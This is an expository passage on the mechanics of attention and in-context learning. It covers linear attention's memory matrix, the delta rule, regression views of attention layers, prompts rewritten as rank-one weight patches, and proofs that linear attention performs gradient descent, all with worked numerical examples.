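Trained models fall between the two limits. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small linear-attention models to recall random pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in their memory matrices, largely regardless of how many other parameters they had or how the memory was divided among heads. Four heads with 16 × 16 matrices, 1,024 numbers in all, retrieved about 32 pairs, twice the number of entries in each key. At that rate, a 64 × 64 matrix would hold about 128 pairs. The comparison with Barnfield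 and colleagues is loose, because these models had to choose among 4,096 possible values and not just the stored ones. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of pairs grew, as expected if interference accumulates.

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a single layer with the same memory size as one layer of their language models. Given 4,096 pairs spread over about 16,000 tokens, additive linear attention recalled 3,018 of them. A fixed-size matrix can therefore hold thousands of pairs, although ordinary language-model training leaves much of that capacity unused.

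### Why softmax would need an infinite matrix

Since a longer $\phi(k)$ gives the matrix more room, it is natural to ask which $\phi$ would reproduce softmax attention exactly. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, answer by expanding the exponential as a Taylor series:

$$\exp(q\cdot k)=1+q\cdot k+\frac{(q\cdot k)^2}{2}+\frac{(q\cdot k)^3}{6}+\cdots$$

Each power is a dot product between longer vectors. For example, $(q\cdot k)^2$ is the sum of $(q_aq_b)(k_ak_b)$ over all pairs of entries $a$ and $b$, which is the dot product of the query's $d^2$ pairwise products with the key's. The regrouping therefore works for each term separately. The term of order $n$ needs a memory matrix with $d^n$ columns. For 64-entry keys, that is 64 columns for the first order, 4,096 for the second and 262,144 for the third, and the number keeps growing without limit. The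 simplest form of linear attention keeps only the first-order term.

No $\phi$ with a finite number of entries can reproduce the exponential scores for every set of queries and keys. If $\phi$ had $m$ entries, any table of scores between queries and keys would have rank at most $m$, meaning that every row would be a combination of at most $m$ of the rows. But when $m+1$ different vectors serve as both queries and keys, their table of exponential scores always has rank $m+1$.

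Stopping the series early gives an approximation, but the memory required rises quickly with its accuracy. *Expanding Attention* (2026) examines the second-order version, $1+x+x^2/2$. For a score of 1 this gives 2.5, close to the exponential's 2.72, but for a score of 5 it gives 18.5 where the exponential gives 148. The approximation is therefore worst for highly selective heads, which depend most on the exponential.

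Under the idealised assumptions of *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), the number of keys a softmax head can tell apart is finite at any fixed temperature, although Schlag and colleagues describe softmax as having infinite capacity. Under the same assumptions, softmax capacity grows exponentially as the temperature falls, while the capacity of plain linear retrieval is only proportional to the length of the keys. The memory of an actual softmax head is also finite, containing only $n$ keys and $n$ values for a text of $n$ tokens.

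The exponential seems to matter more than the division that follows it. Mongaras and Larson replaced the softmax denominator with a rescaling of the output vector's length in language models of about 300 million parameters. The training loss followed that of ordinary softmax almost exactly.

Linear attention can therefore be written exactly in terms of a finite matrix, but softmax attention cannot. Most large language models use softmax attention in some or all of their layers, and Lindqvist and Orvieto still called it the most commonly used variant in November 2026. In hybrid models, the matrix describes only the linear layers.

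### The delta rule: write only the error

Besides being prone to interference, an additive memory can't correct a stored value. If the same pair arrives twice, the matrix returns twice the value. If a key arrives first with the value 3 and later with the value 5, the matrix returns 8.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had introduced in 1960 for training simple networks. The rule follows from asking how wrong the current matrix is about the new pair. The squared recall error and its gradient are

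$$L_t(M)=\tfrac12\|v_t-Mk_t\|^2,\qquad \nabla L_t(M)=-(v_t-Mk_t)\,k_t^\top$$

One step of gradient descent from the previous matrix, with step size $\beta_t$, gives

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Each write still adds an outer product, but it now uses the difference between the new value and the value the matrix already returns for that key. If the two are equal, the matrix doesn't change. The network computes the write strength $\beta_t$ from the token, so it can learn to write strongly for some tokens and hardly at all for others.

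Multiplying the new matrix by $k_t$ shows what one step achieves:

$$v_t-M_tk_t=(1-\beta_t\|k_t\|^2)\,(v_t-M_{t-1}k_t)$$

With a key of length one and a step size of 1, the error on the new pair drops to zero. With a key of length two, the same step overshoots and leaves an error three times as large, with the opposite sign. This is one reason Irie and Gershman recommend rescaling keys to length one.

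Two key-value pairs are enough to compare the methods. The first has key (1, 0) and value 3, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6.

Adding the outer products gives (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4). This matrix returns 6 for the first key and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 for the second, so each answer is too high by 0.6 times the other pair's value.

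The delta rule with step size 1 also starts with (3, 0). For the second key, that matrix returns 1.8 instead of 5, an error of 3.2, so the update adds 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (4.92, 2.56). The second recall is now 5, but the first has moved from 3 to 4.92. Correcting the recall for one key changes the recall for every other key that is not at right angles to it, here by 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92.

The exact least-squares solution is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over both pairs. Here it is (3, 4), which returns 3 and 5.

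| Method | Matrix | Recall for (1, 0), stored value 3 | Recall for (0.6, 0.8), stored value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding outer products | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule, step size 1 | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Exact least squares | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |

Repeating the pairs brings the delta rule closer to the least-squares answer. A second pass lowers the first recall from 4.92 to about 3.69, and each pass after the first multiplies the remaining error by 0.36. The delta rule's result also depends on the order of the pairs, whereas adding gives (6, 4) in either order. If the second pair comes first, the matrix starts as (3, 4), which happens to return 3 for the other key, so the rule reaches the exact solution in a single pass.

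The latest value for a key is sometimes a better target than the least-squares answer. When one key arrives with the value 3 and then with the value 5, least squares gives their average, 4, while the delta rule returns 5. In a text where facts change, a reader often wants the latest value. Schlag and colleagues tested this case with sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys, in which a key could take a new value several times and the model had to return the most recent. The additive rule failed this test and the delta rule succeeded.

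### Attention layers sorted as regressions

The worked example treats recall as a regression problem, that is, as fitting a function that predicts values from keys. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, extend this to a whole family of layers. At each token, the layer fits a function $m$ to the pairs it has received so far, and then applies it to the query:

$$m_t\approx\arg\min_{m}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\|v_i-m(k_i)\|^2,\qquad o_t=m_t(q_t)$$

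"Test-time" means the fitting happens while the model is in use, with the trained weights fixed. Three choices define a layer: the weight $\gamma_i$ on each pair, the class of functions $m$ may come from, and the optimiser that fits $m$.

| Layer | Regression weights | Function class | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step on all pairs at once, starting from zero |
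| Linear attention with forgetting | Smaller for older pairs | Linear | The same |
| Delta rule | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per token, starting from the previous matrix |
| Exact least squares | Equal | Linear | Exact solution |
| Softmax attention with queries and keys of length one | Larger for keys near the query | Constant | Exact solution |

One gradient step from $M=0$ confirms the entry for linear attention. At $M=0$ the matrix predicts zero for every key, so the gradient of the total error is $-\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, and a step of size 1 gives the sum of outer products. This is gradient descent on the examples in a prompt only if the keys contain the examples' inputs and the values contain their outputs.

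Comparing it with the exact solution shows what linear attention leaves out. When there are enough varied keys, the least-squares matrix is

$$M_t=\Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the memory matrix of linear attention. The second measures how the keys' entries vary together, and linear attention in effect replaces it with the identity matrix. In the worked example, multiplying (6, 4) by the inverse of the second bracket gives (3, 4), which removes all the interference. Linear attention with forgetting multiplies the old matrix by a factor below one before each write. It also leaves out the second bracket, but in a weighted regression.

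Wang and colleagues trained single layers to recall key-value pairs with 64-entry keys. Linear attention recalled 64 distinct pairs perfectly at every sequence length they tried, which suggests that performance depends on the number of pairs rather than the length of the text. With 128 pairs, linear attention made errors, but a layer that solves least squares exactly still recalled them all. No linear function of 64 entries can fit 128 arbitrary values exactly, so the improvement must come from reducing interference between pairs enough for the right answer to score highest.

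Exact least squares is slower to compute. The standard method, recursive least squares, keeps the inverse in the formula above as a second matrix and updates both it and the memory one step at a time, which is a poor fit for the parallel hardware used for training. Sequential updating matters less in *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), where the memory stores the outputs of a network's layers instead of its tokens, because the layers have to run one after another anyway.

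Softmax attention fits the table less neatly because its regression weights depend on the query. The layer therefore has no single fitted function to store and must repeat the fit for every query. Each fit is the local constant of the Gaussian smoother, which is why queries and keys in the table must have length one. Wang and colleagues also interpret softmax attention without its denominator as an additive memory with an infinitely long $\phi$. Like linear attention, this memory ignores the correlations between keys.

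Wang and colleagues compared the effects of the different weights in a test without any trained parameters. They generated a sequence whose dynamics changed a quarter of the way through, and had each layer predict the next step from the pairs so far. Linear attention did worst because the entries of the keys were correlated. Exact least squares with equal weights still had a high error after the change because it kept fitting the outdated pairs. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were far from the new queries and so received little weight.

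The framework is useful for classifying formulas, and it correctly predicts some failures. It is less useful for explaining what a layer is for, because the same update can come from more than one objective. Linear attention is a single gradient step on the squared error of all the pairs, and it is also a rough version of the exact solution. Irie and Gershman derive it in a third way, as one gradient step per token on the loss $-v_t^\top Mk_t$, which falls as the recalled value overlaps more with the new one and has no minimum. All three derivations give $M_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$, so we can't tell from the layer's behaviour which objective is the real one.

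## The prompt as a change to the network's weights

Linear attention has a memory matrix only because it drops the softmax. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) keep the softmax and put the changing weights in the MLP that follows attention. They prove that in a transformer block, meaning an attention layer together with its MLP, a small change to the first MLP matrix can replace the prompt without changing the output for the final token. They suggest that this may be why language models can learn in context.

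### Deriving the formula

Let $x$ be the final token, $a$ the attention output at $x$ when the block receives $x$ alone, and $a_C$ the output when a prompt $C$ comes first. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$ and adding a bias $b$ (a fixed list of trained numbers). Everything later in the MLP depends only on the result. To imitate the prompt, we therefore need a change $\Delta W$ that satisfies

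$$(W+\Delta W)\,a+b=W a_C+b,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a).$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

because $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$ cancels the denominator. It exists whenever $a$ is not zero. The numerator is an outer product, so every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the single row $a^\top$. A nonzero matrix with this property has rank one. In the 2017 transformer, the first MLP matrix has about a million entries, but 2,560 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it.

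For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, and let the attention output be (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The prompt shifts the output by (0, 1), so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Other changes work equally well. A matrix with two 1s in its lower row also sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and adding (0, 1) to the bias instead of changing $W$ gives the same output. Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the smallest suitable change to $W$, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it has no effect on vectors at right angles to $a$. That makes it a natural choice, but the prompt alone doesn't determine which change to use. The formula also doesn't save any computation, because we have to run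 attention over the prompt to get $a_C$ before we can calculate $\Delta W$.

In a real block, the residual connection also carries the attention output past the MLP. Changing $W$ can't correct that part, so a second change adds $a_C-a$ to the bias at the end of the MLP. Each block in a stack needs its own pair of changes. Once the first block's output matches, the second block starts from the same vector for the final token as in the original run, and the same argument applies to each later block.

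### From a regression model to Gemma

Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a 10-layer transformer trained on in-context linear regression, with two-entry inputs and 100 examples in each prompt. The patched model without the prompt agreed with the original to about one part in a million. The identity is exact, so a gap this small is consistent with rounding error. The check confirms the algebra and the software, but it would have passed whatever weights the training had produced.

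The original proof doesn't apply to the blocks in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, which have no biases, two input matrices in each MLP instead of one, and normalisation steps before and after the MLP. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) make a rank-one change to each input matrix and put the residual part into a trained vector that scales the normalised output entry by entry. Calculating the new scale requires dividing by the MLP's output, which can give enormous numbers where that output is close to zero.

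They tested Gemma 3 1B on five prompts. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt always chose the same token as the original model with it. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent. Moving most of the correction into the MLP's last matrix brought it back to 100 per cent. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation after the MLP, matched in both formats without this fix.

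In these tests, the researchers computed a new set of patches for every token, with each set absorbing the prompt and all the text generated so far. The method could also fail if a block normalises the MLP's output and has no trainable scale. The MLP can then only contribute a vector of limited length, which may be too short to make up for the missing prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

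### One patch for many inputs

A patch computed for one input may be useless for another. Suppose a second input has an attention output of (0, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. Its patch is a matrix with a single 1 in the upper right. The earlier patch, which has its 1 in the lower left, leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

Adding the two patches happens to work for both inputs, but the result is a rank-two change. It fails for a third input whose attention output is (1, 1) with or without the prompt. Any matrix that is right for the first two inputs must shift the result for the third by (1, 1), when it should not change, so no single change to $W$ is exact for all three.

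Dherin and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise, which they call a thought patch. With $a_i$ as the attention output for sample input $i$ without the prompt and $\delta_i$ as the shift that the prompt causes, the least-squares answer is

$$\Delta W=\Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is the least-squares memory matrix of the previous section, with attention outputs as keys and the required corrections as values. Dherin and colleagues tried it on a single-layer regression model. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) fitted such patches to all the layers of Gemma 3 1B, using five or ten sample inputs for the tasks below. They scored the translations by similarity of meaning and the other answers by exact match.

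| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

They also used patches to store small made-up dictionaries. With 32 entries, the patched model retrieved 91 per cent of the values when the questions had the same wording as those used to fit the patch, but 42.7 per cent when the wording was different. Even with four entries, rewording lowered accuracy from 100 to 83.3 per cent. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting to the form of the prompts.

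A thought patch can fail, unlike the exact identity, so we learn something about the trained model when one works. For simple instructions, different inputs need similar enough corrections that one change per layer can cover most of them. The dictionaries are harder because a good patch has to contain facts that the model never saw in training, and much of what the patch stored was tied to particular phrasings.

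*PatchKV* (2026) applies the idea to long texts. It fits one patch per text to a set of reference queries, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The model still keeps a compressed store of the text's keys and values, and the patch makes up for some of what the compression loses.

### Why the identity explains less than it seems to

Innocenti (2025) called the derivation "remarkably simple" in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, and its simplicity is a reason for caution. The derivation uses only the fact that attention produces one vector with the prompt and another without it. It doesn't explain how attention computes either vector, or whether the difference between them helps with the task.

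The identity therefore holds even for a transformer with random weights, which can't learn regression from a prompt. When Dherin and colleagues trained a one-block model on regression, the loss with the prompt matched the loss with the patch at checkpoints throughout training, regardless of how much the model had learned. The identity also holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention. They read this generality as a hint that in-context learning depends less on the details of attention than on how ordinary networks can turn a change of input into a change of weights. But like the kernel-smoother and fast-weight identities, the formula can't by itself explain what a network learned in training. Any explanation must lie in the shift $a_C-a$, which the formula takes as given.

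*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position and every block, with the normalisation used in most language models, and confirmed it on a five-layer regression transformer. The formula works even when the token given to the block cannot affect the output being reproduced. In a model that generates text, for example, masking keeps the final token from affecting the output at the third position, but the formula still gives a patch that makes the block return that output when given only the final token. The same calculation can turn any nonzero MLP input into any other.

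Innocenti and Achour looked for structure in the patches. The pattern of similarities between patches for different positions was roughly the same from block to block, but the final token's patches, which matter for the prediction, showed no consistent relation across blocks. They left language models to future work.

GPT-J, a 2021 language model, is another awkward case because its blocks run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP never receives its own block's attention output. Goldwaser and colleagues can still write the prompt as a change to the MLP's weights by making the MLP add what attention would have contributed. But in the original model, that part of the prompt's effect bypasses the block's MLP.

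Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalent weight change doesn't show that the transformer runs a matching learning algorithm. They offer the patches as a way to inspect what a prompt does, and prefer rank-one changes partly because these are easier to interpret. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit update among several explanations of in-context learning, next to Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Unlike the exact identity, those two explanations are claims about what a model computes from its examples, and experiments can contradict them.

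### Any additive update can be called gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues go a step further and describe the weight changes as learning. Feed the prompt in one token at a time, and let $a_i$ be the attention output at $x$ after $i$ prompt tokens, so that $a_0=a$. The patched matrix then moves through a sequence $W_0, W_1,\dots,W_n$, which they write as

$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(D_i^\top W),$$

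with step size $h=1/\|a\|^2$ and $D_i=W_0(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a^\top$. The trace here multiplies matching entries of $D_i$ and $W$ and adds up the results. Its gradient is just $D_i$, whatever $W$ is, so each step of "gradient descent" adds exactly the change that the new token caused.

Any sequence of numbers can be written as gradient descent on linear losses. If the temperature is 12 degrees on Monday, 15 on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday, it follows gradient descent with step size 1 on the losses $-3w$ and then $4w$. We can write down each loss only after seeing the change it produces. A non-constant linear loss also has no minimum for the process to converge to. By contrast, the linear-attention weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand implement a gradient descent step on a real task loss.

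The path through weight space isn't unique either. Dherin and colleagues describe another, which absorbs the prompt's tokens into the weights one at a time, starting with the first, while the remaining tokens stay in the prompt. In the example with the identity matrix, if the prompt has two tokens and the second alone would give an attention output of (0, 1), this path ends at a matrix of four 1s, whereas the original path ends at a matrix with a 0 in the upper right. Both matrices turn (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the model's output is no reason to prefer either path.

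Dherin and colleagues concede that any sequence of additive updates is gradient descent on some suitable linear loss. They reply that the substance of their result is the particular form of the updates and how these updates align with explicit fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training on the examples.

The form does carry some information. A token that doesn't affect the attention output causes no update, and in their regression model the updates shrank as the prompt grew, as they would in a learning process that converges. But averaging alone can also shrink the updates. If a head spreads its attention roughly evenly across tokens, the hundredth token moves the average much less than the second did, even in an untrained network.

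The implicit updates also differ in form from fine-tuning updates. A gradient step on one example changes the first MLP matrix by an outer product of an error signal and that example's attention output. The implicit updates all use the current input's attention output instead, so their sum has rank at most one, however many there are. A hundred fine-tuning steps can add up to a matrix of much higher rank. Even if the two methods gave the same answer for one input, they would usually give different answers for others.

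To compare the implicit update with fine-tuning, Dherin and colleagues used a single-layer model trained on regression. They fine-tuned only its first MLP matrix, one example at a time, and measured the error on a test input after each example. They then measured the error after applying the implicit update for the same examples. Averaged over 100 trials, the two errors fell similarly but not identically.

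By the identity, the second curve is the error of the original model with those examples in its prompt. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning and a model trained to learn from prompts both improve with more examples. Two quite different learning methods could produce such curves, especially since the researchers tuned the fine-tuning step size for the task. The task was also very easy, because two noiseless examples are normally enough to determine the function when inputs have two entries. This is weak evidence that the updates align, and it comes from a network trained only on regression, not from a language model.

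## Gradient descent inside linear attention: constructions and proofs

Von Oswald and colleagues built a gradient descent step out of linear attention. The step's loss is the squared error of a linear model on the prompt's examples, so its formula is known before the model processes the prompt. The construction's weights are simple enough to check by hand.

### A gradient step written as attention

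Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks about the input 3. Both pairs fit $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent fits a model $wx$ by starting at $w=0$ and reducing half the summed squared error:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad L'(w)=\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w=0$ the derivative is −2 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −10. A step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1, and the prediction for the input 3 is 3. The errors on the two pairs are now −1 and −2, so the derivative is −5. A second step moves the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each step halves the distance to the right answer.

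To get the same numbers from attention, von Oswald and colleagues put each input in one token with its output. The tokens here are (1, 2), (2, 4) and, for the query, (3, 0), with a zero where the unknown output would go. For inputs with several entries and a starting weight vector $w_0$, the matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\eta I$$

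where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the matrix that multiplies the head's output. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the output. The value matrix computes the starting model's error on each pair, $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$, and writes it in the output slot.

With $w_0=0$, the keys are 1 and 2, the query is 3, and the values are −2 and −4. The scores are 3 and 6, so linear attention returns 3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4) = −30. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −3, which the residual connection adds to the zero in the query token. A final matrix flips the sign, giving a prediction of 3, as before.

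The two routes agree for any numbers, by the same regrouping that gives linear attention its memory matrix:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_{\text{query}}=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The left side updates a weight vector and then applies it to the query. The right side is linear attention with inputs as keys and outputs as values.

The layer also updates the example tokens, changing (1, 2) to (1, 1) and (2, 4) to (2, 2) by subtracting the new model's predictions. A second layer with the same weights works on these residuals and adds −1.5 to the query token's −3, which gives a prediction of 4.5. No token stores the weight $w$, since the layers change the data instead. The query token must be excluded from the keys and values. Including it has no effect in the first layer, where its output slot holds zero, but in the second layer the slot holds −3, and including it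 would change the prediction from 4.5 to 1.8.

Garg and colleagues gave their transformer inputs and outputs as separate tokens, but this construction needs each pair in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also give weights for an earlier layer that uses the position vectors to copy each output into its input's token. The matrices are not unique, since doubling $P$ and halving the query matrix leaves the layer's outputs unchanged.

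### A second construction, and what constructions leave open

A month earlier, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had built gradient descent out of a standard transformer, with softmax, MLPs and normalisation. Their design resembles a small computer. One operation copies entries from a token to a later one. The others work inside a single token: multiplying two stored matrices, dividing by a stored number, and applying a fixed linear map. Each operation takes one transformer layer. A chain of them carries out one gradient step on one example:

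$$w'=w-2\alpha\,\big(x\,(w\cdot x)-y\,x+\lambda w\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, this is the delta rule. On the worked prompt, with $2\alpha=0.1$, the first pair moves the weight to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.92. The prediction is 2.76 instead of 3 because the second step starts from the result of the first, whereas von Oswald's layer processes all the pairs at once. Taking the steps in sequence requires more depth, so a prompt of 40 examples needs 40 times as many layers as a prompt of one.

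Akyürek and colleagues also used the same parts to build exact ridge regression, which has the solution $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The network computes the inverse one example at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, as recursive least squares does. For inputs with $d$ entries, this needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d^2$, while the gradient step needs vectors whose length grows only in proportion to $d$.

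So the same architecture can run gradient descent or ridge regression, depending on its weights, and the two give different answers on most prompts. Neither proof shows which of them, if either, training would produce. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as bounds on the size a transformer needs to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

### One step is the best a single linear layer can do

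Arvind Mahankali, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma took up the question of training in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. Their prompts contain $n$ examples whose inputs have $d$ independent standard normal entries. The hidden vector $w$ has the same distribution, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ blurs the outputs. They prove that every setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss predicts

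$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The proof starts from the best possible predictor for this task, ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. The training loss is therefore a constant plus the average squared distance between the ridge solution and $u$, the weight vector that the linear attention layer in effect applies to the query. A single layer can't compute the ridge solution, because that requires a matrix inverse and the layer only multiplies and adds.

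Two symmetries then simplify that distance. Rotating all the inputs, or flipping the sign of all the outputs, produces an equally likely prompt. When Mahankali and colleagues average over such prompts, the only part of the ridge solution that still affects the layer's training is its overlap with $\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}=C+\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,u-\eta\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\|^2$$

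This formula is more useful than the theorem alone because it applies even if a trained layer hasn't reached the minimum or its matrices don't look like von Oswald's. If the layer's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, its predictions differ from the gradient step's by an average squared distance of exactly 0.01. A construction can't show this because it describes only one setting of the weights.

The best step size brings the result of the step closest to the ridge solution on average. It is $\eta=1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, so more noise means a smaller step. For two noiseless examples with one-entry inputs, $\eta$ is 0.25, and on the worked prompt the layer would output 7.5. A step size of 0.2 would have given exactly 6. But the step size is fixed in the trained weights, so the layer can't take a smaller step for a prompt with unusually large inputs.

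"Optimal" here means the best of a weak class. For inputs with $d$ entries and $n$ noiseless examples, the layer's average squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the error from always answering zero. This is 0.34 when $d=20$ and $n=40$. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 on the same task, so it is not taking just one gradient descent step of this kind.

A single step from zero is also a limited form of gradient descent, because the starting model predicts zero and its errors are just the target outputs. Gradient descent works by correcting the model's own mistakes, and this begins with the second layer.

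Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear target with nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks of any depth. If rotations and sign flips leave the distribution of functions unchanged, the best layer still takes one gradient step on *linear* regression, possibly with a different step size. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any richer structure in the outputs. The original theorem could likewise reflect the layer's limits as much as how it learns.

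### Preconditioning

When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, no single step size works for every direction. Suppose the inputs have two independent entries with variances 4 and 0.25. Given a long prompt, a plain gradient step on the average loss estimates the true weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ as $4\eta w_1$ and $0.25\eta w_2$. With $\eta=0.25$, the first estimate is correct and the second is a sixteenth of the true weight. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which gives each direction its own step size. In this example, step sizes of 0.25 and 4 would make both estimates correct.

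Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that a single linear layer with the lowest loss does this. If the inputs have variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along their main directions, the best step size in direction $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

For very long prompts, the step size approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which is 0.25 and 4 for the two directions in the example. With ten examples in the prompt, the step sizes are 0.21 and 1.43, and the layer recovers on average 83 per cent of the first weight but only 36 per cent of the second. The second term in the denominator shrinks the layer's estimate in directions that a short prompt measures poorly, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

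The preconditioner depends on the hidden vectors $w$ as well as the inputs. Ahn and colleagues drew $w$ with equal variance in every direction. In a corresponding theorem, Mahankali and colleagues gave $w$ more variance where the inputs have less, so that each direction contributes equally to the outputs. Their optimal preconditioner is a scalar multiple of the inputs' inverse covariance matrix, with no extra damping in directions where the inputs vary little.

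In either case, training stores the preconditioner in the weights. The layer therefore uses how the inputs varied on average in training, whereas exact least squares uses how they vary in the current prompt.

### More than one layer

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues fix most of the weights in advance. Each layer keeps von Oswald's value matrix, and training can change only the block of the key–query product that compares inputs with inputs. Whatever that block contains, $L$ such layers perform $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The restriction therefore guarantees that the optimum performs gradient descent, and the theorems concern which preconditioners are best.

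For two layers with symmetric blocks and inputs with equal variance in all directions, they prove that at least one lowest-loss setting uses a separate step size for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they prove only that some settings whose preconditioners are multiples of the inverse covariance have a loss gradient arbitrarily close to zero. Training could stall near such a point, but the point might not have the lowest loss, and they show that the loss can have several such points.

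If the restriction is loosened so that each layer can also change the inputs, near-stationary points combine the gradient step with an operation that shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. For example, if the operation multiplies the inputs' component along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $1-0.1\lambda$, variances of 4 and 0.25 become 1.44 and about 0.24. The ratio between them falls from 16 to about 6, which makes it easier to choose the size of the next gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found this method in networks they trained, and they call it GD++.

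### Whether training gets there

Training might not find a lowest-loss solution. The prediction depends on the product of a value weight and the key–query matrix. If both start at zero, changing either alone has no effect on the prediction, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves them there.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, the idealised training with infinitely small steps, avoids this trap from a suitable start. The value weight and the key–query matrix must start small, nonzero and in balance with each other, and the entries that mix inputs with outputs must start at zero. Those entries then stay at zero throughout. The squared gradient never falls below a fixed multiple of the remaining excess loss, so training can't stall before it reaches the minimum, where the layer predicts

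$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt, and $M$ is the number in the test prompt. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the preconditioner of Ahn and colleagues.

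Because the layer divides by $M$, it avoids the problem Shen and colleagues found in von Oswald's matrices, whose step size is right for only one prompt length. But $\Gamma$ still depends on the training length $N$. With 20-entry inputs of variance one and training prompts of 40 examples, $\Gamma^{-1}$ multiplies every answer by 40/61. As the test prompt grows, the layer's answers therefore approach only 66 per cent of the right size. In general, the error beyond that of the best linear predictor shrinks in proportion to $1/M+1/N^2$.

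The trained layer works well on new target functions. When outputs are noisy or nonlinear, it comes close to the best linear fit if both kinds of prompt are long enough. It also still works when the query comes from an unfamiliar distribution. It fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes, because the preconditioner is then wrong. If every input in the prompt is $c$ times its usual size, the answer is about $c^2$ times what it should be. In the worked prompt, doubling the inputs to give (2, 4) and (4, 8) raises the weight after one step from 1 to 4. Least squares would return the correct weight, 2, in both cases.

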